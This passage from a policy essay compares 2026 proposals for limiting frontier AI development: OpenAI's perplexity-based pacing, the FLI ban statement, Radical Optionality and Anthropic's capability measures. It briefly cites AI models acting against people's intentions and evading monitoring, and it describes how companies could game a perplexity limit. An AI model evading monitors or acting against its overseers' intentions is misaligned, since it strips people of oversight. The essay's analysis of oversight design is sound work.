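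Downes (2026), whose comment *People must remain in control of the future* shares its title with OpenAI's post, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that moves only after a convincing demonstration can still stop a company for years. But "sufficient" gives whoever judges the safeguards a lot of discretion. If developers judge their own safeguards, a company could honestly meet the standard by being more optimistic than its critics.

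### A ban until consensus, and preparation without a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would start from the opposite default. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. People who want superintelligence would therefore bear the burden of proof from the beginning, and they would have to convince both scientists and the public, who might disagree with each other.

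The public condition addresses the complaint that companies impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. The scientific condition is harder to apply, because nobody is responsible for declaring a consensus. If 80% of AI researchers thought the method safe and the other 20% expected extinction, each side could say that the statement supported it. A government adopting the ban would need to appoint a panel and set the majority required, and would probably face a long argument over who belonged on the panel.

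In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI before deciding whether to do so. They reject leaving AI to the market, because companies under competitive pressure may spend too little on safety, and they reject the precautionary principle, partly because strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight. Under their plan, paid for mostly by taxpayers, governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models and adopt legal definitions that officials could update quickly.

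This would make any later trigger more useful. A legislature that decided in 2029 to require proof of safety would already have people who could evaluate it. Winter and Bullock therefore think optimists and pessimists should both support it. But they also write that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing, given what is at stake. That argument is too broad, since a supporter of a complete ban could also make it. Flexible powers can also outlast their purpose, as some critics of Plan A feared. Winter and Bullock leave the burden of justifying restrictions with the government, and somebody would still have to decide when to use the new capacity.

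| Proposal | Trigger | What someone must then show | Who judges | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above the thresholds | Government shows that the risk exists | A judge | Model stays available |
| Amodei's outline | A much stronger model | Nothing during the wait; government needs grounds to block training | Government, with help from embedded evaluators | Work presumably resumes after the wait |
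| Altman and Brockman | Each new capability threshold | Developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | Developers, under shared standards | Developer waits |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Any development of superintelligence | Supporters show scientific consensus and public support | Nobody in particular | Ban continues |
| *Radical Optionality* | A later decision to regulate | Government justifies each restriction | Government | Development continues under observation |

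### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman need some way of telling when an AI has reached a limit. They point to perplexity, a measure that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November. A language model goes through a first stage of training, called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

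(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought limiting perplexity was better than limiting computing power alone, because companies are learning to get more out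 of the same computers.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but thought perplexity was seriously flawed as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

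Kaplan also argues that a company could make its perplexity worse without making its model weaker. In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Suppose one word in 100 contains a Z, and a company trains a model with a perplexity of 4 to give every such word a probability of one in a million. The model's perplexity would rise to about 4.5, enough to comply with a rule against going below 4.2, but it could still write software almost as well as before. Inspectors would notice a missing letter, but a company could find less obvious tricks.

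Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore make AI more dangerous at the same level of ability. Anthropic also warned, as Lorica notes, that companies could use their time under a limit to find better training methods.

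Pachocki had himself acknowledged several difficulties, including advances outside pretraining and the problem of comparing companies. His proposal also allowed for other measurements. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as some other ways of slowing down. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write an acceptable safety case, because it sets a definite number. This is a fair point, but the limit is useful only to the extent that perplexity tracks the danger.

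Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Using several measures would make gaming harder, since a company would have to manipulate all of them. It would also cause more false alarms. If four independent measures each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

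### Jumps past the threshold

A trigger can also fail because capabilities rise in jumps from one model to the next. Suppose that loss of control becomes possible at 140 on Anthropic's scale, and regulators set the trigger at 130 to be cautious. GPT-4o, at 127, would not have set it off. OpenAI could then have trained o1, which scored 142.5, and it would have passed the danger level before anyone tested the finished model. People would withdraw the model and lower the trigger if the harm were repairable, but they might not get a second attempt if it were irreversible.

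Regulators could leave a larger margin. A trigger of 120 would have stopped GPT-4o, but many millions of people used that model without a catastrophe. Testing models repeatedly during training is probably better, because a company can then stop at 132 instead of discovering a score of 142.5 at the end. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check that the company stopped. They would still need to know roughly where the danger begins, and nobody has established that for loss of control.

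Proponents can reply that waiting for legislators would be slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello. A trigger already in law could take effect the day after an alarming test. This is a strong argument for agreeing on triggers early, even if people also want some restrictions before the first trigger is met.

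### Commitments that companies can withdraw

OpenAI's proposals rely, at least at first, on companies keeping their word. Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The organizers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

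Amodei answers people who want a pause by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a much weaker promise than a conditional pause, which requires a company to stop at the trigger and continue only with evidence of safety. Amodei's promise lets the company continue until evidence of danger convinces its own leaders, who have a great deal of money and reputation invested in the conclusion that it is safe.

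But competition does make voluntary commitments harder to keep. If five companies decided independently, and each had a 90% chance of keeping a commitment for a year, the chance that all five would keep it would be 59%. Their decisions would not be independent, because each company would be more tempted to abandon the commitment once a rival had. Anthropic's reversal is therefore evidence against relying on voluntary triggers, and some evidence for putting triggers in a law that binds every developer in a country. Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, and no company could repeal it alone.

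Buterin's agreement has the same weakness, because no court would enforce a promise by commentators to support a slowdown after mass unemployment. The promise might still embarrass those who changed their minds, and a legislature could use it as a draft for a law.

### Rules that suit the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the 2026 proposals and would have to follow them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is using safety rules to protect itself from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Experts told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the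 alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Amodei would answer that Anthropic wants to start a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for this purpose, and has begun working with embedded evaluators before any law requires it. That is some evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere executive can still write a rule that happens to favor his company.

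A common limit on capability would hurt the leading companies most, because they would have to stop while their rivals caught up, so it would be a poor way to protect their lead. Requirements for audits and embedded evaluators would be easier for a rich company to afford than for a new one, although lawmakers could reduce this advantage by applying them only to the most capable models. The draft bill is more open to criticism because it would override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped for another contract might still hesitate to report bad news.

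Even when evaluators have access, the public may not be able to check their results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern when developers are racing each other, and METR disclosed that material had been redacted. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

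If evidence of that kind decided whether a company had passed a trigger, outsiders would have to take the answer on trust. Lawmakers could require companies to show the unredacted evidence to a government office and to a second evaluator that the company did not choose. They could also have the government select the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so no evaluator would depend on the company it was judging.
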